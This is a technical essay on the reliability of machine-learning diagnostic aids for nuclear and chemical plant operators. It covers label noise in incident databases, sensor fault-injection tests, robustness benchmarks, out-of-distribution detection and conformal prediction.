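Here b is the chance that the operator would be right alone, and f is the chance that the tool is right. When the two disagree, q is the chance that an operator who is right keeps their decision, and r is the chance that an operator who is wrong accepts the tool's. The tool therefore corrects a wrong decision in (1 − b) × f × r of cases and causes one in b × (1 − f) × (1 − q). Lee and colleagues assumed that q and r were both 50% for skilled operators. With those values, the tool helps only if it is right more often than the operator would be alone.

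Their full model is more detailed, but it also shows that a fairly accurate tool can do harm. It gives these chances of failing to shut the reactor down:

| Operator and aids | No aids | Tool 99.9% reliable | Tool 99% reliable | Tool 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, diagnosis tool only | 1.74% | 1.40% | 1.66% | 2.92% |
| Skilled, with digital displays and procedures too | 1.74% | 0.50% | 0.95% | 1.95% |
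| Novice, with digital displays and procedures too | 2.33% | 0.70% | 1.33% | 2.72% |

A tool that was right 95% of the time made both kinds of operator perform worse, even with the other aids. By comparison, Bye gives 94% as an example of the accuracy AI engineers might quote.

The researchers had no measurements for the tool's reliability or for q and r, so these results depend on assumed values, and they modelled one operator instead of a crew. The formula also treats the tool's errors as independent of the operator's, which is doubtful in a scenario built around failed sensors. If the failed sensors mislead both, the tool will be wrong more often in the cases where the operator needs it. A separate paper, *A method for identifying instrument faults in nuclear power plants* (Kim and Seong, 2008), looks for the faults most likely to mislead operators by comparing how readings move in each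 accident with how operators expect them to move.

Xiao and colleagues' software uses a language model to apply the NRC's human reliability analysis method while the operator works, and it simulates how long each task will take. If the estimated risk of operator error is high, the software may only make suggestions, and a person must approve every action. The estimate covers the operator's time, workload, confusion and likely mistakes, but not the chance that the neural network identified the wrong event. A wrong procedure that was easy to follow could therefore score as low risk. The calculation can also take up to 150 seconds, which is long in a fast emergency. Xiao and colleagues tried the system on one reactor shutdown scenario. They report recruiting three graduate students but later refer to six participants. The network identified the event correctly, so the trial did not test what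 happens after a wrong diagnosis.

Flehmig and colleagues made a less common measurement of how error passes from one stage of the hydrogen adviser to the next. The first stage estimates how fast gas is leaking, and the second uses that estimate to forecast the hydrogen concentration. The second stage's average error was 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen when it was given the true leak rate, and 2.5 points, about 40% more, when it used the first stage's estimate. They consider this acceptable because the automatic shutdown remains in place. However, hydrogen becomes flammable in air at 4%, so an error of 2.5 points could easily put a forecast on the wrong side of that limit.

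The average also hides the first stage's severe underestimates of leaks above one gram per second, because few of the 32 tests had leaks that large. These underestimates make the forecast too low, so the adviser would understate the hazard of the most severe leaks. The adviser also fixes its estimate of the leak rate after ten seconds, so an early mistake lasts for the rest of the leak. The second stage receives that estimate as a single number, so the confidence bounds on the operator's map leave out the first stage's uncertainty. A separate warning appears when the first stage's seven networks disagree.

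### The missing input numbers

All of these methods need inputs from elsewhere. In the worked example, suppose that each of the first four probabilities could be half or twice the stated value, with the 60% capped at 100%. If operators catch 20% of fault-caused errors and 70% of the rest, wrong actions occur in between 0.5% and 4.9% of emergencies, and the share of wrong actions caused by sensor faults could be between 3% and 88%.

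Better inputs are hard to get. Maintenance records can show how often sensors fail in normal running, but an emergency may damage the sensors, as happened with the overheated gauge at Fukushima. Developers can inject faults to measure how a model responds to bad readings, and researchers can put crews in simulators to measure how often people catch wrong advice. Those results apply to the model and crew tested, and both can change. Designers of small modular reactors, for example, often propose smaller crews because the plants will be more automated. The Swedish nuclear regulator, SSM, notes in *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026) that no reliable operating data yet support that assumption. Until someone measures these rates for a particular plant, the plant's owner cannot use the calculation to decide whether to spend money on better sensors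 or on a better model.

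## Past incident records as labels

Developers could estimate these missing rates from incident databases, which hold tens of thousands of accounts of what went wrong at real plants, many with a named cause. They can also use the recorded cause as a label, the answer that a model learns to give or that a test counts as right. Both uses assume that the recorded cause is the true one, but it is often somebody's judgement from incomplete evidence. Engineers call errors in these labels "label noise".

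### From incident to label

The owner of a US nuclear power station must send the regulator a licensee event report within 60 days of discovering a reportable event. *Licensee event report system*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the report to include a short abstract, a narrative that an engineer from another plant could follow, approximate times, the safety systems that operated, and the make and model of each failed component. The owner must also give the cause of each equipment failure or personnel error, "if known", so the owner is the first to decide what caused the event.

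After an incident record is written, someone else assigns it to a category. Idaho National Laboratory, which codes event records for the NRC's risk models, has experts sort each record into "failure" or "not failure". If n of N records are failures, the estimated failure probability is n/N. The laboratory lists "cherry-picking" from event records and small values of n among current problems. When n is four, moving one record to the other category changes the estimate by a quarter.

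A computer model can do the sorting instead. It learns from records that people sorted earlier, so it also learns their habits.

Sorting incident reports is much easier than diagnosing a plant. Reports are written after the event and may state outright that a transmitter had failed. A program can sort such a report by finding that sentence, without diagnosing the fault itself. A high score at sorting reports is therefore weak evidence of how well a decision support system would work with live readings.

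### What the main databases hold

The European Union's accident database, eMARS, dates from 1982. National authorities must enter a report for any accident that counts as "major" under the Seveso Directive, the EU law on sites that hold dangerous substances. The form has sections for causes, consequences, emergency response and lessons learned. These requirements stayed the same when a new agency took over the database in January 2026, according to the European Environment Agency's *About the Industrial Safety site*. The European Commission warns that the detail varies considerably between reports, and that annual statistics are unreliable for the latest three years. The public version leaves out the names and locations of sites to encourage honest reporting. This is sensible, but it also prevents outside developers from matching a report to the plant's sensor logs.

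France's ARIA database holds over 66,000 events, about 7,000 of them abroad, according to BARPI's *Inventaire des incidents et accidents technologiques survenus en 2025* (2026). BARPI, the environment ministry's office for analysing industrial accidents, gathers information from emergency services, inspectors, companies and the press. It counted about 1,500 accidents and incidents at regulated French sites in 2025, and France notified only two of them to the EU as major accidents. But most events in ARIA have little to do with control rooms. Waste handling and farming had the most events in 2025, while the chemical and pharmaceutical industry had 158.

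The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has records at three levels of detail. Owners must report an accidental release that kills someone, puts someone in hospital or does at least $1 million of damage, generally within eight hours. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2024) does not require them to state a cause. The board received over 500 such reports in five years, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Volume 3 of Chemical Incident Reports*. It has also published short accounts of 94 incidents, each with a "probable cause". These accounts are based on what companies submitted, as CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Volume 4 of Incident Reports* (2026) explains.

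Full investigations like the one at Texas City are much rarer. The University of Michigan School of Public Health's *Refinery fires, other chemical disasters may no longer get safety investigations* counts 102 since 1998, or about four a year. Future investigations are uncertain. King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* reports that Congress gave the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) $14 million for fiscal 2026 after the president had proposed closing it. CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* repeats the proposal to end the board's funding.

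US licensee event reports are more uniform than any of these, but they can omit sensor faults that would be especially useful to developers of signal validation software. One of the main reporting criteria covers events that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job. Under this criterion, owners need not report the failure of a single component if redundant equipment in the same system was available. A faulty sensor can therefore go unreported if its backups worked.

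### Where the labels go wrong

Incident databases, like accident investigations, omit most near misses. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), which analyses formal event reports from Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025, warns that such reports may also under-represent brief confusion that operators resolved themselves. If operators catch nine in ten false readings before anything reportable happens, a model trained on the reports has data on only the remaining tenth, and will underestimate how common false readings are and overestimate how often they end badly.

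The number of reports also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. Recorded events at regulated French sites rose by nearly 25% in 2025. BARPI links this rise to preparations for compulsory online reporting, which reminded companies of their existing duty to report. A model trained on these records to predict the rate of incidents would count the additional reports as additional incidents.

Many records have no firm cause. BARPI knew the direct causes of 79% of the 2025 accidents at regulated sites, but it knew the root causes, such as poor training or a missing inspection, of only 35%. Some recorded causes are also provisional. In December 2025 a chemical reactor in the Rhône area exploded and killed two workers. BARPI's inventory, which uses data extracted on 1 April 2026, tentatively links the explosion to hydrogen released during the treatment of silicone oil. France's industrial accident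 investigators had opened their own inquiry. A developer who copied the database that spring would have kept the tentative cause even if the investigators later found a different one.

Waiting for the final report creates a different problem, because investigators use evidence that nobody had during the emergency. The best answer from the readings available at the time may have been "a sensor fault or a real loss of level, and we cannot tell which". A test that uses the final cause as its label marks this answer as wrong and a lucky guess as correct.

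Accidents also have several causes, and the categories may not suit the question. *L'analyse des incidents et des accidents* (Xhaard-Bollon, 2025) describes the eight kinds of direct cause in ARIA, including equipment defects, human actions, loss of process control and latent dangers. None is specific to instruments. A broken level sensor would count as an equipment defect, the absence of a high-level sensor as a latent danger, and an overflow resulting from either as a loss of process control. Buncefield had a stuck gauge, a missing padlock and an overflow, so it fits at least three categories. ARIA can record them all, but a classifier that gives one answer per report has to leave out at least two.

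The choice of cause label can be arbitrary even for a simple event. In May 2025 a maintenance worker at Olin's plant in Freeport, Texas, opened a live chlorine system and released about 8,000 pounds of the gas. The operations team had mistakenly isolated and tagged a nearly identical set of pipes. The CSB describes the incident both as a worker's mistake and as part of a pattern of ineffective safety management, so one coder could reasonably choose "human error" and another "management".

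Definitions also change over time. US nuclear plants once had to report whenever any "engineered safety feature" operated, but their lists of these features differed, and several left out emergency diesel generators, which matter greatly to safety. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) replaced the phrase with a single list from January 2001, and the regulator expected fewer reports as a result. In France, BARPI's *Inventaire des incidents et accidents technologiques de l'année 2019* (2020) introduced a separate count of accidents, because the database was nearly complete for these but not for lesser events. A model trained on records from before and after either change may treat the effect of the new rule as a change in how failures occur.

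For a diagnostic model, the most serious omission from incident reports is the sensor history. The model takes in hundreds of readings over time, but a report contains a few paragraphs and some approximate times. Neither US reporting rule requires the instrument log. The board could compare the false and calculated levels at Texas City because it carried out a full investigation.

Labels for actions are even less reliable than labels for causes, because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. Operators interfered with the emergency pumps at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, but only the Three Mile Island accident destroyed a reactor core. A dataset that labelled actions by their outcome could therefore mark the same mistake as acceptable in one record and wrong in the other. Outcome labels would also mark some good decisions as wrong. In the earlier influence-diagram example,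 starting the standby pump was the better choice, but waiting would have turned out better in 30% of such cases.

### How people and models sort reports

Careful human coding produces small datasets. *Analysis of human errors in nuclear power plant event reports* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) classified the human errors in 190 licensee event reports with a modified version of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a standard scheme. Projects that use models work with far more reports but coarser categories.

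Xian and colleagues (2025), in *A knowledge-informed large language model framework for U.S. nuclear power plant shutdown*, searched a dataset of 10,928 events for those that could start an accident while a reactor is shut down. A simple classifier first uses 44 keyword and phrase patterns to screen out irrelevant reports. A language model then sorts the remaining events into four types. The language model is based on BERT, a 2018 design far smaller than current chatbots, and the researchers trained it further on examples of shutdown events.

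The first stage removed more than 97% of the irrelevant events, and the language model reached an average accuracy of 95.1%. Both figures are good, but neither is the error rate of the whole process. If 10,000 of the events were irrelevant, up to 300 could still pass the screen and mix with about 900 genuine ones. The accuracy figure measures agreement with the existing labels, some of which may be wrong. Xian and colleagues list label noise among the difficulties in this field, along with a shortage of labelled data and uneven numbers of events of each type.

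The NRC's own experiment gives a clearer idea of what such a tool is worth in daily work. Homiack, in *Advancing NRC Event Analysis*, describes a classifier that picks out reports involving human performance. It is not a language model but a naïve Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate clue. Its data were 14,533 records from 1993 to 2017, a period that includes the change of reporting rules in 2001. For an average year of 137 reports, the expected results are:

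| | Model flags the report | Model sets it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Report involves human performance | 43 | 2 |
| Report does not | 71 | 21 |

The model finds 43 of the 45 relevant reports, so its recall, the share of true cases that it finds, is 96%. Its precision, the share of flagged reports that are relevant, is only 38%, compared with 33% if every report were flagged. Homiack favoured recall because a person will read every flagged report anyway. The tool would still be useful, saving 23 readings a year, or 17% of the work.

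Homiack also shows which words the model relies on. "Crew" and "briefing" point towards human performance, while "corrosion", "capacitor" and "lightning" point away from it. The model therefore depends on how the plant described the event. If a report attributes the event to a failed capacitor and leaves out that a technician fitted the wrong one, the model will probably miss the technician's error too.

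More recent work tries to extract more than one category. *Failure Event Mining With Fine-Tuned Large Language Model* (Zhang, Sohag and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find statements of cause and effect in US nuclear failure reports. A chain of causes would suit an accident like Buncefield better than a single label, but it still can't include a cause that the report's author missed.

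To interpret these scores, we need to know how often two people would give the same report the same label. If trained coders agree on only 85% of reports, a model that matches one coder 95% of the time has learned that coder's preferences in addition to the subject. Homiack does not report how often the people who labelled the NRC's records agreed with each other.

### A worked example of label noise

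In a hypothetical database of 1,000 incident records, faulty instruments caused 50 of the incidents. Of those 50 records, 30 (60%) are correctly labeled as instrument faults. Of the other 950, 3% are wrongly given the same label, or 28.5 on average.

| | Labelled "instrument" | Labelled "other" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly caused by instruments | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Truly caused by something else | 28.5 | 921.5 | 950 |
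| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

About 58 records carry the "instrument" label, but only 30 of them are labeled correctly. A 3% error rate produces this many false labels because it applies to a group 19 times as large as the group of true cases.

Suppose a perfect model identifies exactly the 50 true cases. When its developers test it on these labels, only 30 of its 50 answers count as right, so its measured precision is 60%. It appears to have found 30 of 58.5 cases, a recall of 51%. For comparison, a second model copies every label, including the mistakes, and a third always answers "other".

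| Model | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60% | 51% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Copies the labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Always answers "other" | None | 0% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

The model that copies the mistakes in the incident records scores better than the perfect model on every measure. Accuracy is especially misleading because it differs by only one percentage point between a perfect model and one that never finds an instrument fault.

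The labels also put the share of incidents caused by instruments at 5.9%, close to the true figure of 5%, because the wrongly marked records happen to roughly offset the missed ones. An engineer could use this share in a risk calculation without much harm, but if the individual records were used to train a model, nearly half of its "instrument" cases would be mislabelled.

### Ways to improve the labels

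The usual remedy is double coding, in which two people label each record independently and a third settles their disagreements. If both coders had the error rates in the example and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 92% of records. That sounds reassuring, but most of the agreement is about records that are obviously not instrument faults. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between coders, corrects for this:

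κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

The observed agreement (Po) is 0.921 and the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.890, so kappa is only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two coders would disagree on about 79 records, which is more than the number of true cases.

Double coding works less well when both coders make the same mistake for the same reason. If a report never mentions that a gauge was stuck, both coders will probably miss it, and their agreement will make the label look correct. This is the common-cause failure described earlier, except that the shared source of error is a report rather than a sensor.

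With an "undetermined" category, coders no longer have to put records under "other" when the evidence is missing. The category could be large, since for root causes in France it would have covered 65% of the 2025 accidents. Developers should report how many records they put there, because leaving these records out of a test removes the hardest cases and raises the score.

Experts can also use maintenance records and interviews to relabel only the test set, which takes less work than relabelling everything. In the example, they might recheck all 58 or so records labelled "instrument" and a random 200 of the rest. They would expect to find only about four missed instrument faults among those 200, so their estimate of the total missed would still be rough.

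Once experts have estimated the error rates, they can correct the total:

true share = (labelled share − false-mark rate) / (catch rate − false-mark rate)

This gives (0.0585 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03) = 0.05, the correct 5%. It does not show which records are wrong.

Noise-aware training takes the same error rates into account. If the model gives a probability q that instruments caused an incident, the training program calculates the probability of an "instrument" label as 0.6q + 0.03(1 − q). Suppose the model gives an instrument fault a probability of 0.95, but the label is "other". Ordinary training gives a penalty of 3.0 on the usual logarithmic scale, which pushes the model hard towards the label. The correction reduces the penalty to 0.85 because it accounts for the 40% of instrument faults that the labels miss.

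This simple version is weak because it treats mistakes in the labels as random, when real ones follow patterns. If one company regularly blames operators for instrument faults, or older reports rarely mention calibration, the model can learn that pattern. Relabelling is expensive, but I would trust only relabelled records for a test set.

### Simulated accidents instead

Simulators avoid many of these problems because the developer chooses the fault and so knows the right label. *Deep Transformer Networks for Time Series Classification* (2021) used 10,000 simulated scenarios that begin with a station blackout, the loss of a nuclear plant's main and backup alternating-current power. Some also include leaks from pump seals or a relief valve that fails to close. A simulator also provides a complete history of every variable it calculates, while incident reports almost never contain such a full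 record.

Simulation can also improve the labels for actions. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) created up to 100,000 reactor scenarios in which a model chooses how to move the control rods. Several different movements can produce the same change in power, so a single "correct" answer would be misleading. They ran each proposed movement in a simulator and judged it by the result, which isn't possible for actions that nobody took in a real accident.

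But a simulator's labels are exact only for the simulated plant. The blackout study modelled a "typical" reactor with four cooling loops, and its scenarios followed the branches that its developers had drawn. Lee, Roy and colleagues say that their work does not yet address sensor faults or operation outside normal conditions, which is a large gap for emergency use. A simulator that passes the true water level straight to the model would never produce a false reading like the one from Fukushima's overheated gauge unless someone also simulated the gauge.

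Simulated accidents are better than incident records for training a tool that diagnoses faults from sensor readings, because most incident records don't include the readings. The records are more useful for deciding what to simulate. Label noise matters much less for that purpose, because a single well-documented report of a gauge that reads high as its pipe dries out is enough reason to add that fault to the simulator.

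## Fault-injection tests of diagnostic models

Simulated accidents can be used to estimate how often a diagnosis is wrong after a sensor fails, which is one of the missing rates in the probability chain. In a fault-injection test, researchers take a simulated accident whose cause they know, corrupt one of its sensor readings, and check whether the model still identifies the accident correctly. Jeonghun Choi and Seung Jun Lee, at South Korea's Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology, published two such studies of reactor accidents in 2020. Broader benchmarks followed in 2026, mostly using data from settings other than process plants.

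### Breaking one sensor at a time

In *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System*, Choi and Lee (2020) started with a recurrent neural network, which processes data step by step and retains information from earlier steps. They used it to distinguish nine kinds of event, such as a large coolant leak, a ruptured steam generator tube or a broken steam line. Its inputs were 41 readings covering the 15 minutes after reactor shutdown, generated by a simplified simulator of a Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor. A diagnosis counted as correct only if the right event remained top-ranked from 200 seconds after shutdown until the end. With no sensor faults, the network met this standard in all 453 test accidents.

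Choi and Lee then corrupted one of seven important sensors. They started each fault in the first second because a pilot study had shown that early faults were the most harmful. The reading either stuck at zero or drifted up or down at two or ten times the real rate of change. Accuracy fell to 82.7% across 15,855 faulty cases.

| Faulty sensor | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Radiation in the steam system | 60.0% |
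| Containment pressure | 68.7% |
| Coolant temperature | 83.1% |
| Steam generator water level | 87.6% |
| Reactor coolant system pressure | 93.0% |
| Coolant flow | 93.2% |
| Reactor vessel water level | 93.5% |

The earlier worked example assumed that 60% of undetected sensor faults lead to a wrong diagnosis. For this network the figure was 17% on average and 40% for the worst sensor.

False readings from the steam-system radiation sensor led the network to misdiagnose many accidents that release no radioactivity into the steam. Radiation there is the main sign of a ruptured steam generator tube, so a false reading could easily hide a rupture, but only 36 of the 453 test accidents were ruptures. Even if the network missed all 36 under each of the five faults, that would explain only 180 of the roughly 905 wrong diagnoses for this sensor. The other 725 or more were misdiagnoses of other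 kinds of accident.

These tests included readings stuck at zero, which Choi and Lee had left out of their first study because operators would easily notice them. The tests did not include a gauge stuck at a plausible value, as happened at Buncefield.

### Finding and replacing the bad reading

That first study dealt with detecting the fault. Choi and Lee (2020), in *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations*, trained a second recurrent network to give each sensor a "consistency index" between 0 and 1. The simulator supplied the true value as well as the reading, so they could calculate the relative error ε and label each training example:

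C = (1 − ε)² if ε is 10% or less, and C = 0 if it is more

A reading that is 10% off scores 0.81, and anything worse scores zero. In a real emergency nobody knows the true value, so the network has to estimate the index from how all the readings change together.

In 2,152 tests with working sensors, the index never fell below 0.7, and in 9,277 tests with drifting or frozen sensors, it always fell below 0.3. Choi and Lee set the limit at 0.7, the top of the gap between these ranges, to catch faults sooner. However, they chose it after seeing these results, and they excluded faults whose error never exceeded 10%. They also warn that adding more accident types could produce false detections.

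Detection took 116 seconds on average. The network caught a rapid drift in containment radiation within three seconds in one type of accident, but it took almost six minutes to catch a slow drift in the core outlet temperature during a coolant leak. The IAEA recommends that operators finish diagnosing an accident within 15 minutes.

Once the index drops below 0.7, the system treats the reading as missing. The diagnostic network cannot accept a blank, so Choi and Lee tried two repairs in the second study. Missforest fills in the value. It uses a random forest, the averaged output of many decision trees, to predict the missing reading from the others. The alternative, GRU-D, is a modified diagnostic network that gradually discounts the missing input:

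value used = γ × last good reading + (1 − γ) × the sensor's usual average

The weight γ shrinks towards zero the longer the sensor goes without a good reading. If a pressure gauge's last good reading was 150 bar, its average is 100 bar and γ has fallen to 0.6, the network uses 130 bar. The network's memory also decays in a similar way.

| Condition | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No fault | 100% |
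| One faulty sensor, no repair | 82.7% |
| Repaired with GRU-D | 96.8% |
| Repaired with Missforest | 100% |

Missforest needed about nine seconds to compute its values, while GRU-D added almost no delay. The test conditions favoured a perfect score, since the other 40 readings were all correct and the software's training had covered the same kinds of accident. An unfamiliar accident would be harder to diagnose, because Missforest would fill the gap with a value typical of a familiar accident.

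The faulty sensor also seems to have been known in advance in the repair test. In their 2021 paper *Application of Sensor Fault Tolerant Accident Diagnosis Model*, Choi and Lee acknowledged that they had evaluated the two networks separately, and they connected them. The detector had to find each fault while the accident unfolded, and GRU-D did the repair. Faults began 10, 40, 80 or 120 seconds after the shutdown.

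| Time after shutdown | No fault | Fault, no repair | Fault, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 86.8% | 79.2% | 84.7% |
| 50 s | 89.6% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| 100 s | 100% | 95.4% | 98.2% |
| 150 s | 100% | 92.4% | 100% |
| 300 s | 100% | 88.2% | 100% |

Without repair, accuracy rises as the symptoms develop, then falls as the drift builds up. It is lower at five minutes than at two and a half, so a crew that waited that long for more evidence would have been worse off. The repair removes this late decline but helps little in the first minute, when more than one diagnosis in ten is wrong even with sound sensors.

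### The 2026 benchmarks

Choi and Lee tested one kind of network on one simulated reactor. Three benchmarks from 2026 compare several models under more kinds of fault. In all three, the most accurate model on clean data was often a poor choice once sensors failed.

The test closest to process plants concerns virtual sensing, which means estimating a quantity that no instrument measures directly. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) used nine datasets on subjects such as air quality, heart rate, battery charge and racing cars. One came from the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant that Alhazmi also used. They corrupted one sensor at a time with ten types of fault, including a constant offset, drift, noise, wrong scaling, spikes and a stuck reading.

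ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had the lowest error on clean data. With injected faults, its error averaged 2.1 times the clean level, the worst result of any model, and on the battery data it rose ninefold. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, averaged 1.3 times its clean error without special preparation. Overall, stuck readings increased error the most.

On the chemical plant, six of the nine models stayed within 1% of their clean error on average across 33 sensors, but most of those sensors may matter little to the one concentration the models had to estimate. For each of the six standard models, at least one fault of half the maximum severity or less made it no better than always guessing the average. The models may not have been much better than guessing even without faults.

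Brandt and colleagues tried three ways of training a model to withstand faults. All three reduced the relative damage but made the model less accurate on clean data. The most useful method for a control room blanks out whole sensors at random during training. When a detector then found the faulty sensor and replaced its reading with the average, the error was only about 3% above the clean level. This is good evidence for Choi and Lee's approach of detecting faults and then repairing them, but the result depends on the detector working.

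SensorFault-Bench tests forecasting rather than diagnosis, and none of its data come from a process plant. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) used records from a wind turbine, an electricity transformer, Beijing's air monitors and Californian freeways. Their eight faults include drift, noise, weakened signals, spikes, stuck sensors, missing data and timing errors such as a stretched or compressed signal. They compared seven forecasters, judging each by its performance under the fault that affected it most. The Beijing data were the only set on which the forecaster with the lowest error on clean data also had the lowest error under faults.

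Even a forecaster that repeats the last value had a 32% higher squared error on the wind turbine data under its worst fault. Chronos-2, a large model pretrained on many kinds of data, was less accurate than this simple method on the clean turbine data, and it lost more accuracy to faults than any other model on the transformer and freeway data. Training for robustness helped only in some cases. One method made models more robust on the turbine and air data but more fragile on the freeway data.

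The third benchmark uses recordings from MAST, a British experimental fusion machine that ran until 2013. Its plasma lasted two or three seconds at a time and could collapse suddenly, which is called a disruption. In *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, Gupta (2026) asked four models to predict the plasma current a tenth of a second ahead under six kinds of sensor failure. The most accurate model, a transformer, was one of the two least robust, and XGBoost was the most robust. The largest increase in error, 212%, occurred in a recurrent network when the sensors failed just before the prediction, because it relied most on the latest readings. XGBoost's error rose by up to 37% under this fault, which Gupta could only approximate for that model.

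Gupta also used the predictions to trigger an alarm. The recurrent network's alarm warned of 52% of disruptions when the sensors worked, but none when sensors failed just before the disruption. Replacing the lost readings with their averages raised this to 100%, although the same replacement could make the predictions less accurate. The 100% is weak evidence that the alarm works, because all 50 test runs ended in a disruption and an alarm that always sounded would have scored the same. Gupta says the false-alarm rate cannot be estimated from these data. Gupta also trained each model only once.

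### Declining to answer

A diagnostic model can still give the right diagnosis when a sensor fails, but not when the accident is of a kind missing from its training data. An ordinary classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the accident types in its training data, so it has to pick one of them. According to *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* (2023), which covers nuclear power, such models often assign unknown faults to known classes with too much confidence.

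Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995), in *Nuclear Power Plant Transient Diagnostics Using Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that a classifier should label an event outside its knowledge "don't-know". Later designs add a separate check, called out-of-distribution detection, which scores how far an input differs from the training data. *Accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification during power-increasing operation* pairs a recurrent network with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and then rebuild it. An autoencoder tends to rebuild unfamiliar patterns less accurately than familiar ones, so a large rebuilding error suggests an accident the model was not trained on.

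Researchers test these checks by withholding an accident from training. *Generalized Out-of-distribution Fault Diagnosis (GOOFD) via Internal Contrastive Learning* (2023) did this with one fault in the Tennessee Eastman process, and labelled every case that scored below a threshold as unknown. The method works well only if known and unknown cases get clearly different scores, and the scores often overlap. On a public set of simulated reactor accidents, a detector called SCOPE had to recognise whole families of accident left out of its training. *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* (Ohemeng and Sheldon, 2026) reports that it scored 0.884, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one unfamiliar and one familiar accident chosen at random, the detector would rank the familiar one as stranger about 12% of the time. A simpler distance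 measure scored 0.820.

Ohemeng and Sheldon used that same distance measure for the easier task of telling accidents from normal operation. It flagged 96.6% of accident samples and wrongly flagged about 1% of normal ones. With a sample every ten seconds, that means three or four false alarms an hour. They then added a small drift, equal to half of a reading's normal spread, to the sensors to imitate a hacker. The detector flagged only 1.5% of these samples, barely more than its false-alarm rate. A check that detects accidents reliably can therefore miss small sensor errors that might mislead a diagnosis.

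An unusual pattern may mean a new kind of accident or a broken gauge, and operators cannot tell which from a single anomaly score, even a better one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the operator a list of possible accidents instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the list will include the true one. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers set aside n calibration cases that the model did not train on. They give each case a score for how poorly the model's output fits the true answer, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true accident. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as a limit, where

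k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the error rate that they are willing to accept. The list for a new emergency then contains every accident whose score is within the limit.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and α is 10%, so k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the list includes every accident with a model probability of at least 20%. If the model assigns 55% to a coolant leak, 35% to a ruptured tube and 10% to all the others combined, the operator sees the first two.

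The list is guaranteed to contain the true accident at least 90% of the time, even with a poor model, though a poor model produces longer lists. This is because, if the new emergency comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases (a condition statisticians call exchangeability), its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

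A drifting sensor breaks the condition. The model then tends to give the true accident a lower probability than it did in calibration, so the accident's score lands near the top of the ranking more than 10% of the time. A different plant or operating mode can have the same effect. The guarantee also holds only on average across all emergencies. Tube ruptures made up 8% of Choi and Lee's test accidents, so with a similar mix, the lists could omit the true accident in every rupture and still include it in 90% of all emergencies.

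Studies in other fields show that coverage, the share of lists containing the correct answer, can fall far below its target when conditions change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage fell from 97% to 22%, against a target of 90%, when a kidney disease model was applied to a new group of patients. Some models still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, and that answer was wrong about three times in four. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain tasks through the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Coverage dropped by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard tests detected the changed conditions in all eight tasks but gave almost no indication of which models would fail.

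Developers can partly restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, but there may be no such cases for a rare accident.

If a model was not trained on a type of accident, none of its lists can contain the right answer. The best result is an empty list, which amounts to declining to answer. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) measured how often this result occurs when a model classifies light from exploding stars. At the 90% setting, 77.5% of the lists for unknown types wrongly named exactly one known type. At a looser 80% setting, 40% of the lists were empty.

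A weaker guarantee produces more refusals because it raises the probability that an accident needs to get on the list, which leaves the list empty more often. With nine possible accidents, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 11%, so the list can never be empty once a stronger guarantee lowers the cut-off below that. I would therefore not rely on conformal prediction alone to recognise a new kind of accident.

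Industrial use of the method is recent. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) applies it to faults in machine bearings. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) reported no known use in nuclear engineering, though researchers have since tried it on simulated reactor accidents.

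### Checking a diagnosis and trying again

A model can also check for signs that its diagnosis is wrong. *Validation and Re-diagnosis Using Consistency Check Algorithm* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2021) describes a two-stage system for diagnosing abnormal events that come before an emergency. The first stage picks one of 19 procedures, and the second picks the relevant part of that procedure. If the first choice is wrong, no part fits, and the second stage's output tends to waver between several parts, drop suddenly or settle on none. When the software detects any of these patterns, it switches to the second-best procedure.

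They tried two kinds of recurrent network on 9,890 simulated cases:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 33 | 16 |
| Wrong diagnoses flagged by the check | 7 | 13 |
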